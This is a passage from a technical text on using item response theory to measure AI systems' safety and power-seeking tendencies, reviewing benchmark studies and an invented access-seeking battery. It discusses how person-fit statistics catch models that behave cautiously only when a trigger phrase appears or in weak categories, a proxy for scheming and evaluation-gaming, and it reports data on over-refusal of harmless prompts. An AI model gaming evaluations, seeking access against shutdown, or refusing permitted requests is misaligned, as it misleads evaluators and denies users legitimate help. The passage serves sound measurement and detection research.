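Several models could usually describe the same response matrix. One latent dimension may be enough. The systems may also lean toward or away from the keyed options in particular scenarios, or two tendencies may affect choices in all the scenarios. The analyst fits a model for each possibility and compares how well the models predict the choices.

It makes sense to fit four models to the invented battery of 20 items: one dimension (the 2PL) and two exploratory dimensions, each with and without testlet effects. The comparison is unfair without the model that has both two dimensions and testlet effects, which is easy to leave out. If some systems misread the server notice, the second dimension of a model without testlet effects can capture their answers to the server items. That model will then fit better than the 2PL even though no second tendency runs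 through the battery. Comparing the two models that have testlet effects shows whether a second dimension still improves the fit once each scenario has its own term.

The candidates must also include a one-dimensional model. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) studies programs that try to recognise machine-written text. It compares models with 2, 3, 5, 10 and 15 dimensions and selects the one with five. That may suit the study's purpose, but the comparison could not have shown that one dimension was enough.

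### How software finds the estimates

Most fitting methods search for the item parameters that make the recorded responses most probable. They differ in how they handle the respondents' positions, which are also unknown.

In marginal maximum likelihood, the software calculates the probability of each respondent's whole row of answers at many values of the position θ, then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to values near the middle of a normal curve. With 15 values per dimension, a one-dimensional model needs 15 calculations for each row and a four-dimensional model needs 50,625 (15⁴).

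Joint maximum likelihood instead treats every respondent's position as another parameter to estimate. This is much faster, but the number of parameters grows with the number of respondents. Chen and Li (2020), in *Determining the Number of Factors in High-dimensional Generalised Latent Factor Models*, warn that the usual penalties for extra parameters may then be unsuitable. They propose a criterion that adds a penalty to −2 times the log-likelihood. For a complete matrix with N respondents and J items, each dimension costs

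max(N, J) × log(min(N, J))

For 100 respondents and 20 items, the penalty for an extra dimension is 100 × log 20, or about 300, so the criterion favors adding one only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 150. Chen and Li prove that, under certain conditions, the criterion selects the right number of dimensions as N and J both grow without limit. It also selected three dimensions for a personality questionnaire designed to measure three traits.

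Several AI studies use variational inference, which replaces the exact probability distribution of the unknowns with a simpler one that software can fit quickly.

These methods all improve an initial guess step by step, and they can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Analysts therefore usually start from several random guesses, perhaps twenty, and keep the solution that fits the training responses best. When several solutions fit about equally well, the analyst should compare their predicted probabilities instead of their discriminations, because equivalent solutions can have different axes and therefore different discriminations.

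Even if all the starts agree, they may have missed the best solution. The analyst can check for this by comparing nested models. The Rasch model is a 2PL with equal discriminations, so the best-fitting 2PL must fit the training responses at least as well as the best-fitting Rasch model. Adding dimensions or testlet effects also can't make the best fit worse. If the larger model does fit the training responses worse, the search stopped too early or the method's prior assumptions pulled the estimates away from the best fit. Either way, the comparison is poor evidence about the number of dimensions.

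### AIC, BIC and parallel analysis

Because a larger model can always fit the training responses at least as well, its fit to them can't justify an extra dimension by itself. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) add a penalty for each parameter:

AIC = 2k − 2 log L and BIC = k log n − 2 log L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the sample size and log L is the log-likelihood. Lower values are better. Suppose 100 systems take the invented battery and the analyst gets these results from marginal maximum likelihood:

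| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 40 | −1,150 | 2,380 | 2,484 |
| One dimension plus testlet effects | 45 | −1,120 | 2,330 | 2,447 |
| Two dimensions | 59 | −1,112 | 2,342 | 2,496 |
| Two dimensions plus testlet effects | 64 | −1,108 | 2,344 | 2,511 |

If she had fitted only the two models without testlet effects, the second dimension would have lowered AIC from 2,380 to 2,342, and she might have reported a second tendency. But adding testlet effects to the one-dimensional model instead lowers AIC more, with far fewer parameters. When both models have testlet effects, the second dimension raises the log-likelihood by 12 but adds 19 parameters, and both criteria get worse.

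BIC depends heavily on whether n is the number of respondents or the number of responses. The penalty per parameter is log n, which is 4.6 for 100 respondents and 7.6 for 2,000 responses. With marginal maximum likelihood, n is usually the number of respondents.

Furr (2017), in *Bayesian and frequentist cross-validation methods for explanatory item response models*, shows that information criteria estimate how well a model will predict new answers from the same people if the likelihood takes their positions as given, or answers from new people if the likelihood averages over positions.

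AIC cannot justify deleting an item. *Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model*, a study of a work-disability questionnaire, points out that information criteria can compare only models of the same data, and removing an item changes the data. If an analyst removes three of 20 items and AIC falls, the lower value does not show whether the other 17 share a dimension.

Parallel analysis uses eigenvalues instead of fitted models. In the version the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, the analyst generates many random matrices the same size as the real one and keeps a dimension only if its eigenvalue is larger than most of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. This method is poor at distinguishing one dimension from two, and so is the alternative of shuffling the values within each column of the real matrix.

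### What held-out prediction tests

The analyst can also test predictions directly by hiding some responses, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. In five-fold cross-validation, she divides the data into five parts and hides each part in turn. The usual measure is log-loss, which is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the option the system chose, averaged over the hidden responses. Lower values are better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.69.

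Stenhaug and Domingue (2022), in *Predictive Fit Metrics for Item Response Models*, distinguish predicting a known person's missing response to a known item from predicting all of a new person's responses. In a battery built from scenarios, the analyst can also hold out whole scenarios. These three tests can give different results for the same item response model.

#### Holding out single responses

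In the earlier example with items 11 and 12, half the systems at θ = 0 suspect that the retirement notice is a mistake and half accept it. A one-dimensional model can predict only the average probability, 0.39, for a hidden response to item 12, which gives a log-loss of 0.67.

If the model also has a dimension for the server scenario and the response to item 11 is in the training data, it can predict 0.61 for systems that took the keyed option on item 11 and 0.25 for the rest. The log-loss then drops to 0.60. The extra dimension predicts hidden responses better, but it describes only how systems read one notice.

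If the analyst hides the answers to both items, the model has no information about how a system read the notice, so the log-loss for item 12 is 0.67 with or without the scenario dimension.

#### Holding out respondents

The analyst can check whether item parameters carry over to new systems by estimating them from some systems and testing them on others. But if she scores each new system's whole row of answers jointly, adding a scenario dimension still improves the score, because answers within a scenario are also correlated in new systems. In the example, the combined log-loss for items 11 and 12 falls from 1.34 to 1.27.

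The new systems also shouldn't be closely related to those in the training set. If ten AI models derive from the same open model, a random split will usually put some in the training set and some in the test set, and an item response model can then score better on the test by fitting quirks that the ten share. Holding out one family of AI models at a time is a stricter test.

#### Holding out whole scenarios

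To find out whether a tendency crosses scenarios, the analyst should predict a system's behaviour in one scenario from its behaviour in others. For example, she could fit the model to all 20 items for 80 systems. For each of the other 20 systems, she would estimate a position from the 16 items outside the server scenario, then predict the four server answers. She should score those answers one at a time, for the reason just given, and repeat the test for each scenario. (If she hid the server answers from every system, she would have no item parameters to predict with.)

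Total scores give a rougher version of this test. Suppose latent responses correlate at 0.6 within each scenario. Each item then correlates at 0.70 with the sum of the other three in its scenario, whether or not responses correlate between scenarios, so a hidden response looks easy to predict. The total for the server scenario correlates at 0.42 with the total of the other 16 items if latent responses correlate at 0.2 between scenarios, and at 0 if they don't correlate between scenarios.

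A common goal should produce good prediction across scenarios, but other common causes can produce it too. Poor prediction for a single scenario is harder to interpret, because the keyed options in that scenario may do little to serve the goal.

### Few or clustered respondents

In a small sample, every system above a certain point on θ might take the keyed option on item 13 while none below it does. A steeper curve always fits these answers better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. An analyst can prevent this with a prior on the discrimination, which adds an assumption, made before she looks at the data, about which values are plausible.

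Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much priors help. They randomly split their language models into two halves, fitted the 2PL to each half, and took the 25 items with the highest discriminations in one half. Without priors, these items kept on average 28% of their discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two benchmarks that contain requests for harmful help. With priors on discriminations and intercepts, the figures rose to 68% and 76%.

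An analyst who used an unregularised fit to find the best indicators of a goal would therefore pick many items by chance. But the prior has to suit the battery. For discriminations in the 2PL, the researchers used a log-normal prior, which allows only positive values. That would cause trouble in a battery with opposing items, where some discriminations should be negative. For their multidimensional models, they used a normal prior centred on zero, which allows both signs.

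In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four estimation methods across 18,000 simulation conditions. The methods were marginal maximum likelihood, variational inference, a neural network method, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws repeated random samples of the unknowns. They generated the response matrices under three item response models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks.

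The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle them sometimes gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. Abilities in real pools of AI systems are often not normally distributed, since they can be skewed or clustered. The study examined rankings, predicted performance and item characteristics rather than the number of dimensions, but a multidimensional comparison relies on the same item parameters and needs more of them.

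Clustering can also make several differences look like one dimension. Suppose the 100 respondents are 50 near-copies of one model and 50 near-copies of another. Each item then has two keyed rates, one for each group. The 2PL has two parameters per item, so with the groups at θ = −1 and θ = 1, it can match both rates on every item if it allows negative discriminations.

If a pool contains only two groups of identical systems, one group may be more diligent, more eager for access and looser with company rules than the other, but all three differences lie along the single line between the groups. With m such groups, the data can show at most m − 1 dimensions. Systems within a real family vary, so the limit isn't exact, but an analyst who finds one dimension in a pool with two large families should check whether it also appears within each family.

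### Eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (August 2026) used two methods to count the dimensions in their eight safety benchmarks. They applied both to the 134 models with a valid score on every retained item.

The first was the factor analysis mentioned earlier, which started from each model's position on each benchmark. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers judged fit with two standard indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a factor model fits than one that assumes no correlations. It was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, against a conventional minimum of 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit, and values under 0.06 count as close fit. It was 0.32 with one factor and never fell below 0.06, whatever the number of factors. One version of parallel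 analysis kept three factors and another kept two.

The high CFI for three factors isn't very strong evidence. Eight benchmarks have only 28 correlations between them, and a three-factor model uses 21 free loadings to reproduce them. The contextual harm factor also depends mainly on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks that the researchers scored by string matching, so it may partly reflect that scoring method.

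The other method was to fit multidimensional item response models directly to 5,055 items. To test held-out prediction, the researchers estimated item parameters from four fifths of the AI models and calculated the likelihood of the remaining AI models' complete rows of responses.

| Dimensions | Held-out log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | 552,807 | 582,104 |
| 2 | −266,803 | 526,926 | 570,869 |
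| 3 | −260,009 | 514,439 | 573,025 |
| 4 | −257,724 | 509,751 | 582,976 |

BIC is lowest with two dimensions, while AIC and held-out prediction error are lowest with four, the largest number tested. A permutation version of parallel analysis gives an upper limit of 22 dimensions, but the researchers warn that such limits are too high when there are far fewer models than items.

The gains in held-out prediction shrink quickly with each added dimension. The second dimension adds 14,718 to the log-likelihood, the third adds 6,794 and the fourth adds about 2,290. Averaged over about 677,000 responses, these gains are 0.022, 0.010 and 0.003 per response. The researchers treat two dimensions as well supported and the third as modest further structure, which seems fair. They say they can't cleanly decide between two and three.

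The BIC result depends on taking n as the number of models, the usual convention for this kind of fit. Each parameter then adds 4.9 to BIC. If n were the number of responses, each parameter would add 13.4, and BIC would be lowest with one dimension (about 668,000, compared with about 700,000 for two). The held-out results are therefore better evidence against a single dimension than BIC is.

But they don't establish that every extra dimension spans several benchmarks. Each benchmark has its own style of question and scoring method, so it works like a very large testlet. The researchers scored each held-out model's row as a whole, so a dimension that describes only one benchmark can still improve the score. Some of the structure does span benchmarks. Even with one dimension, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, both benchmarks of harmful requests, have strong positive loadings (0.92 and 0.90), while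 OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, has a negative loading (−0.64).

### The HarmBench audit

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether HarmBench by itself measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that includes four datasets of such requests. Average pass rates on three of the datasets were 0.92 to 0.94, which left little variation to analyse. The pass rate on the fourth, HarmBench, was 0.67.

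The matrix had 81 models and 398 items:

- 199 standard items, which ask for something harmful directly
- 99 contextual items, which put the request inside a longer scenario
- 100 copyright items, which ask the model to reproduce protected text

In each of five random splits, the researchers hid 20% of responses, fitted each model from twenty random starts and kept the start with the best training fit. Their exploratory models let every item depend on every dimension. One confirmatory model had a separate dimension for each of the three kinds of item, and another had one for each of seven subjects, such as cybercrime and harassment.

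The table gives the main results. The researchers reported the held-out figures. The training log-losses are calculated from the reported AIC, by subtracting twice the parameter count to get −2 log L for the training responses and then converting that to log-loss. Predicting 0.67 for every response would give a log-loss of 0.63.

| Model | Held-out log-loss | Training log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, Rasch (1PL) | 0.330 | 0.314 |
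| One dimension, 2PL | 0.470 | 0.466 |
| One dimension, 3PL | 0.322 | 0.292 |
| Two dimensions, exploratory | 0.287 | 0.244 |
| Three dimensions, exploratory | 0.284 | 0.243 |
| Ten dimensions, exploratory | 0.284 | 0.247 |
| Three kinds of item, Rasch | 0.263 | 0.244 |
| Three kinds of item, 2PL | 0.258 | 0.225 |
| Seven subjects, 2PL | 0.255 | 0.218 |

The 3PL is a 2PL with a floor for each item. The exploratory models with four to nine dimensions had held-out log-losses between 0.282 and 0.285. The researchers conclude that one dimension is not enough. They prefer the model with three kinds of item because it predicts almost as well as the one with seven subjects and has fewer parameters.

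#### The one-dimensional baseline

The one-dimensional 2PL predicts held-out responses much worse than the simpler Rasch model, with a log-loss of 0.470 compared with 0.330. Overfitting can't explain this, because the 2PL also fits the training responses worse, at 0.466 compared with 0.314. Since the 2PL includes the Rasch model as a special case, the estimation must have missed the best solution by a wide margin, even with twenty starts. The figures don't show whether the search stopped early or the priors in the variational method interfered.

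The one-dimensional 2PL's log-loss of 0.470 is therefore a poor baseline. The three-dimensional 2PL improves on it by 0.212, but improves on the one-dimensional 3PL by only 0.064. The researchers use the 3PL for their main comparison, and the three-dimensional model did better in all five splits. Moving from one dimension to three also reduces the Rasch models' log-loss by 0.067. Neither Rasch model estimates discriminations, so errors in those estimates can't explain the improvement. The results therefore still count against a single dimension, but the advantage of three dimensions is less than a third of what the 2PL baseline suggests.

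The exploratory models have a similar problem. The three-dimensional exploratory model can reproduce any solution of the three-dimensional confirmatory 2PL, so its best possible fit to the training responses is at least as good. But its training log-loss is 0.243, higher than the confirmatory model's 0.225. The ten-dimensional exploratory model fits the training responses slightly worse than the two-dimensional one. The estimation method, rather than the responses, could therefore be why the researchers found that prediction hardly changes between two and ten dimensions.

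#### Redundant difficulties

In the exploratory models, each item has a separate difficulty for every dimension. With two dimensions, the passing probability depends on

a₁(θ₁ − b₁) + a₂(θ₂ − b₂) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)

The difficulties affect the probabilities only through the total in the final bracket. For example, if both discriminations are 1, difficulties of 0 and 1 give the same probabilities as difficulties of 0.5 and 0.5. So an item needs only one intercept, however many dimensions the model has.

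With d dimensions, the researchers therefore count 398(d − 1) too many difficulty parameters. The excess is 398 of the 1,754 parameters in the two-dimensional model and 3,582 of the 8,770 in the ten-dimensional one. Each redundant parameter adds 2 to AIC and ln(n) to BIC, which is about 10.2 because they set n to the number of training responses, roughly 25,800.

Removing the redundant parameters reduces AIC for the two-dimensional exploratory model from 16,112 to 15,316 and BIC from 30,421 to about 26,400. This reverses one comparison. By the reported BIC, the one-dimensional 3PL (28,001) beats the two-dimensional exploratory model, but by the corrected BIC it loses. The confirmatory three-dimensional 2PL still does better than every exploratory model, with an AIC of 13,707 and a BIC of 22,183, so the researchers' choice of main model doesn't depend on the error. (Fonseca Rivera and colleagues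 use one intercept per item, and their AIC and BIC match the correct parameter counts.)

Even the corrected BIC should not be the only basis for choosing a model. The researchers count each AI model's position on every dimension as a parameter, and Chen and Li consider AIC and BIC doubtful in that situation. BIC also ranks the models oddly. The three-dimensional Rasch model comes first at 19,110, but the one-dimensional Rasch model, at 21,066, ranks ahead of the three-dimensional 2PL, even though the 2PL predicts hidden responses far better.

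#### The eigenvalue check

Stewart and colleagues also compared the eigenvalues of the item correlations with those of random matrices that had the same pass rates. Several eigenvalues were larger than the random cut-off. The researchers say only the largest eigenvalue should exceed the cut-off if the data reflect one factor plus noise.

Several large eigenvalues are weak evidence against a single trait, though, because one trait can produce a large second eigenvalue when pass rates differ widely, as in the earlier difficulty example. With 398 items split evenly between pass rates of 90% and 10%, and the correlations from the noisy version of that example, the second eigenvalue is about 23. For random data with 81 respondents and 398 items, the largest eigenvalue is only about 10.

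#### Without the copyright items

Whether an AI system reproduces protected text probably depends a good deal on what it memorised in training. In the three-dimensional model, the standard and contextual dimensions correlated at 0.785, and the copyright dimension correlated with them at 0.451 and 0.603. Copyright items might therefore account for all the evidence against a single dimension.

The researchers tested this by removing them. They drew five new splits and compared a one-dimensional 2PL with a 2PL that had separate dimensions for standard and contextual items.

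| Model without copyright items | Held-out log-loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 0.293 | 0.0891 |
| Standard and contextual dimensions | 0.278 | 0.0851 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The two-dimensional model had the lower log-loss in all five splits, by 0.0149 on average. This baseline looks much better than the 0.470 for the full set, but because the same software produced it, its training fit is also worth checking against a Rasch model.

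The advantage is much smaller than the 0.064 for the full set. It appears in all five splits, but these use the same 81 models and overlapping responses, so they aren't independent tests. They show that the result doesn't depend on which responses were hidden, but not that it would hold for other models.

The researchers caution that the result doesn't establish two distinct tendencies. Their splits hold out single responses, so when they predict a model's answer to one contextual item, most of its answers to the other 98 are in the training data. A model that fails to apply its refusal rules in long prompts would fail many contextual items together, and the contextual dimension would predict those failures well even if the model's willingness to help with harmful requests were the same across all items.

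To measure how far refusal carries over between the two kinds of item, the researchers could hold out all the contextual answers of some models and predict them from those models' answers to the standard items. The correlation of 0.785 suggests these predictions would be fairly good. To find out why the standard items don't fully predict the contextual answers, the researchers would need to change the items. For example, they could give each model the same request both directly and inside a long scenario, and add equally long scenarios with harmless requests to see whether length alone changes how the models respond.

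## Other causes that can look like one goal

Suppose the invented battery passes every check so far. One dimension predicts hidden responses about as well as two, and it predicts well even when the analyst holds out a whole scenario. That dimension could still be something other than a pull toward access. In AI systems, the most likely alternatives are a general readiness to refuse, poor comprehension of the scenarios, recognition that they are a test, and quirks of the scoring method.

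As with pull and diligence, the analyst needs items or conditions in which the goal and the rival cause lead to different choices.

### Readiness to refuse

Most keyed options in the battery are acts that a cautious system might consider improper, such as claiming another team's credit. A system that declines anything doubtful will decline them in all five scenarios and get a low θ. A permissive system will get a high θ even if it has no interest in access.

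Safety benchmarks have the same ambiguity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models' positions on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. An analyst with only HarmBench and SORRY-Bench could not tell whether their common dimension was safety or a general tendency to refuse.

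*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found that, across 32 models, those that refused a larger share of toxic prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

Safety training may help explain why refusals of harmful and harmless prompts are linked. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models that learn to refuse harmful requests pick up linguistic cues from the training examples, and some of those cues are harmless. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that strengthened refusal by pushing a model's internal activity along one of several directions. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together whichever direction the researchers used.

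Other studies find no such link. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of −0.03 between refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to toxic ones. Five of the models show how varied the combinations were on OR-Bench:

| Model | Unsafe answers to toxic prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
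| Airavata 7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.0% | 9.5% |

A single scale from permissive to strict can't describe both Airavata, which is often too permissive and often too strict, and Qwen, which is rarely either. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a similar result for 72 models, with a rank correlation of −0.10 between safety violations and refusals of harmless instructions.

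The studies may disagree partly because they count different things. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of toxic prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers, so a model could do well by answering a toxic prompt harmlessly. They also tested only 21 models, so their result is compatible with any correlation between roughly −0.46 and 0.41. The analyst therefore needs to measure refusal strictness in the same systems that are given the propensity battery.

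The most informative items let a system keep its access by refusing a request. For example, an administrator asks the system to delete its own copy of the customer file, and refusing scores 1. The request should look risky enough for a strict system to refuse it. A system that wants to keep the data will also refuse, but these two systems make opposite choices on the original items.

If every item has an overall discrimination of 1.5, the latent correlations are as follows:

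| What drives the choices | Two original items | An original item and a refusal item |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pull toward access | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Only refusal strictness | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| Both equally, if they are uncorrelated | 0.44 | 0 |

The original battery gives the same correlation in all three cases.

Another check is to compare matched requests. *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark of requests that would shift power, compares refusals across similar requests instead of looking at the overall refusal rate, because earlier results suggest that the overall rate is a trait of the model. In the invented battery, item 1 could be paired with a version in which the system can renew a colleague's login instead of its own. A strict system should tend to decline both, so subtracting one keyed rate from the other removes much of the effect of strictness.

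### Comprehension of the scenario

Suppose half the systems understand the scenarios and take each keyed option 10% of the time. The other half lose track of who owns what and choose at random, so they take each keyed option 50% of the time. Any two items then correlate at 0.19, whether or not they share a scenario. The battery looks one-dimensional, but the systems with the highest θ are the ones that got confused and chose at random.

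To check whether the dimension reflects reading comprehension, the evaluator can ask factual questions in a separate session, such as when the login expires and who owns the spare credit. She can also add choices that need equally careful reading but have nothing to do with access. If the dimension disappears among systems that answer the factual questions correctly, it probably reflected comprehension. If it remains, comprehension can't be the whole explanation.

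The analyst could instead include the comprehension score as a covariate and interpret the remaining variation. But more capable systems usually understand more, and if they also seek access more often, this adjustment will remove some of the variation caused by the goal along with the variation caused by confusion.

A system can also look safe because it did not understand a harmful prompt. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested models on harmful prompts in ten languages. To check for this problem, they used a language model to look for signs of incomprehension in responses from xAI's Grok models. Such signs appeared in 2.2% of the responses in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali, and correcting for them changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than one percentage point. However, the check could detect only visible confusion, such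 as a request to translate the prompt, so it would have missed cases where a model half understood a prompt and politely refused.

### Recognition that it is a test

A system that recognises that it is being tested may behave more carefully throughout. If some systems recognise tests more often than others, or react to them more strongly, their keyed rates will be lower in all five scenarios, and the analyst will find a single dimension.

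An experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gives an idea of how large this effect could be. They used a system prompt that told models they were in an evaluation and should behave with maximum caution. Applying the prompt to every HarmBench item raised a model's estimated θ, where higher means safer, by a median of 1.69. The standard deviation of θ across models is about 1. Because the prompt also told models to be cautious, the result doesn't show that recognising a test is enough to make them more careful.

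In a propensity battery, the evaluator can write two versions of each item: one with obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder names, and one that looks like ordinary work. The evaluator estimates θ from the test-like versions and uses it to predict choices in the ordinary-looking ones. If the predictions are poor, the dimension depends on the test setting. Good predictions are harder to interpret, because a capable system may recognise both versions as tests. The evaluator can ask each system in a separate session how likely each scenario is to be a test and use the answers as a covariate, but a system may not report its suspicions accurately.

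### Person-fit statistics

A system might also change its behaviour on only some items. Person-fit statistics can reveal this by measuring how probable a respondent's row of answers is, given its θ and the item parameters. To calculate the usual statistic, l_z, the analyst sums y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) over the items to get the row's log-likelihood, then subtracts the expected value of this sum and divides by its standard deviation. A strongly negative l_z means the answers fit the item response model unusually badly.

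Suppose the model predicts that a system will take each of ten mild keyed options with probability 0.9 and each of ten severe ones with probability 0.1. If the system takes nine mild options and one severe one, its l_z is 0. If it takes five of each, its total is still 10, but its l_z is about −6. A system that takes severe options, such as disabling shutdown scripts, but passes up mild ones, such as keeping ordinary logins from lapsing, must be responding to something besides θ.

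Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this method on 196 HarmBench items, using three wordings of their caution prompt. One applied to every item, one only to the harm category where the model was weakest, and one only when a trigger phrase appeared. They flagged a run if its l_z was −0.87 or lower, a cutoff that also flags 10% of the 171 unmodified models.

| When the model was told to be cautious | Runs flagged |
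|---|---|
| In its weakest harm category | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| When a trigger phrase appeared | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| On every item | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Uniform caution is hard to detect because a model that is careful on every item gives much the same pattern of answers as a naturally careful one. Detection also depended on the prompt's wording. The statistic flagged 18% and 20% of uniform runs under two prompts, but 70% under a third that gave the model an incentive. Comparing a model's θ on 40 items with an earlier estimate flagged 84% of uniform runs. Together, the two methods caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind, but the comparison requires an earlier estimate made when the model behaved normally.

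The evidence comes from only 92 runs, in which the models followed explicit instructions. The researchers note that these models may be easier to catch than scheming models that vary their answers more strategically, and that their experiments don't show whether the methods would detect a model trained to evade them.

Even with these detection rates, many flags would be false alarms. If five systems in 100 changed their behaviour selectively, the analyst would expect to flag four or five of them and nine or ten of the other 95.

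A low l_z doesn't explain why a row is unusual. A system with a narrow goal of avoiding shutdown could be flagged because it takes the keyed option mainly on the server items. A normal l_z isn't evidence of a goal either, because if the dimension is really refusal strictness, the answers of an ordinary strict system will fit it well.

### The scoring method

Some scoring programs count an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot". A system that often uses those phrases will appear to refuse more than one that declines in other words. This difference in style can produce a method dimension, along which respondents differ because of the way their answers are collected or scored. For items scored with one method, the probability of a 1 depends on

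a(θ + m − b)

where m is the respondent's extra tendency to score 1 under that method. If the analyst scores every item the same way, the responses depend only on θ + m, and adding items won't separate the two.

#### The third factor in the eight safety benchmarks

The contextual harm factor in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study may partly reflect how the benchmarks were scored, because it rests mainly on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which correlate at 0.58 and are the only two benchmarks scored by string matching. This explanation is an inference from the study's tables, and the researchers don't test it. They scored each benchmark with its prescribed method and don't report rescoring AdvBench or Health-ORSC with another.

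The content of AdvBench and Health-ORSC doesn't obviously explain why they belong together. The researchers list AdvBench, along with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, as a test of refusing harmful requests. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes Health-ORSC as a measure of over-refusal and safe completion in health.

Scoring style alone could produce a correlation of 0.58 only if it accounted for 58% of the variance in both scores, which seems too much. But the contextual harm factor correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness, so the AdvBench and Health-ORSC scores probably also both reflect some general readiness to refuse. Scoring style would then have to explain only the rest of the correlation.

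Evidence on string matching is mixed. Cui and colleagues found that it differed from GPT-4's judgements by only 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for another. Al Hasan and Biswas consider it unreliable for newer models, which often refuse partially or add a safety warning before complying. Even a small average error can create a dimension if a few models have an unusual style.

The direct test is to rescore the same answers with a different method. If the correlation between AdvBench and Health-ORSC then falls to what refusal strictness predicts, string matching was responsible for the third factor. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* data set makes this kind of test possible for another benchmark because it includes the raw answers of 26 models. Its compilers used one refusal-phrase classifier for both harmful and harmless prompts, but scored refusals as 1 on the harmful set and 0 on the harmless set.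 Differences in phrasing could therefore push the two scores in opposite directions even if models were equally strict. (String matching can't explain the negative correlations that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found with OR-Bench-Hard, because they didn't use it for any of those three benchmarks.)

Using a language model as the judge can cause the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge in the cross-language study, the rate of unsafe answers rose by 3.8 percentage points for a Grok model, 3.1 for GPT-4o mini and 0.8 for a DeepSeek model. Unequal shifts like these change the systems' positions, whereas an equal shift for every system would change only the item difficulties.

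In the invented battery, tool logs can show whether a system renewed its login, and a judge can read the transcript and decide whether it tried to keep access. An analyst who has both scores for every item can correlate the log score on one item with the judge's score on another. If a dimension appears only when both scores come from the same method, it probably reflects the scoring method rather than a goal.

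### Differential item functioning

The causes considered so far can affect the whole battery. Other causes may affect a few items in one group of systems, which can show up as differential item functioning (DIF). An item has DIF if respondents from two groups have the same θ but different probabilities of choosing the keyed option. If θ is the only systematic influence on an answer, systems with the same θ should have the same probability of choosing that option, whichever developer built them.

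The Mantel-Haenszel method checks for DIF by sorting respondents into bands with similar θ and comparing the groups within each band. Suppose 20 systems from each of two developers respond to item 1:

| Band | First developer: renewed the login | Second developer: renewed the login |
|---|---|---|
| Lower θ | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Higher θ | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The method combines the bands into one odds ratio:

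sum of (AD/N) / sum of (BC/N)

In each band, A and B are the numbers of the first developer's systems that did and didn't renew the login, C and D are the corresponding numbers for the second developer, and N is the total. The result here is (1.35 + 2.4) / (0.35 + 0.4) = 5, so at a similar θ, the first developer's systems have about five times the odds of renewing the login that the second developer's have. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

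Stewart and colleagues divided θ into three bands to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on the 398 HarmBench items. They simulated 5,000 matrices without DIF and recorded the largest statistic in each. They flagged an item as suspicious if its statistic exceeded 95% of these maximums. They also ran a logistic regression that used θ directly.

| Models matched on | Items flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Items flagged by logistic regression |
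|---|---|---|
| A single HarmBench score | 13 | 17 |
| Separate scores for standard, contextual and copyright items | 1 | 2 |
| Separate scores for seven subjects | 2 | 5 |

One explanation for the drop is that the single score mixes several tendencies. Suppose one developer's models are better at refusing copyright requests and the other's are better at refusing contextual ones. Two models with the same total score, one from each developer, would then differ on both kinds of item, even though models with the same score on one kind would be equally likely to refuse any item of that kind, whichever developer made them.

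The drop would also occur if the developers really differed. Suppose one developer trained its models specifically not to reproduce song lyrics, and this raised their pass rates on all the copyright items. Their copyright scores would rise too, because those scores come from the same items. Matching models on the copyright score would then remove the difference the analyst was looking for. The researchers make this point and don't claim to have ruled out real differences between developers.

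Weaker signs of DIF also remain. When each item is compared with its own 5% cutoff, 94 items exceed it under the single score and 50 under the three separate scores. Chance alone would produce about 20. With only 32 models, the strict test may miss real differences. But models from the same developer share training methods and aren't independent, which may inflate the number of items flagged under the single score.

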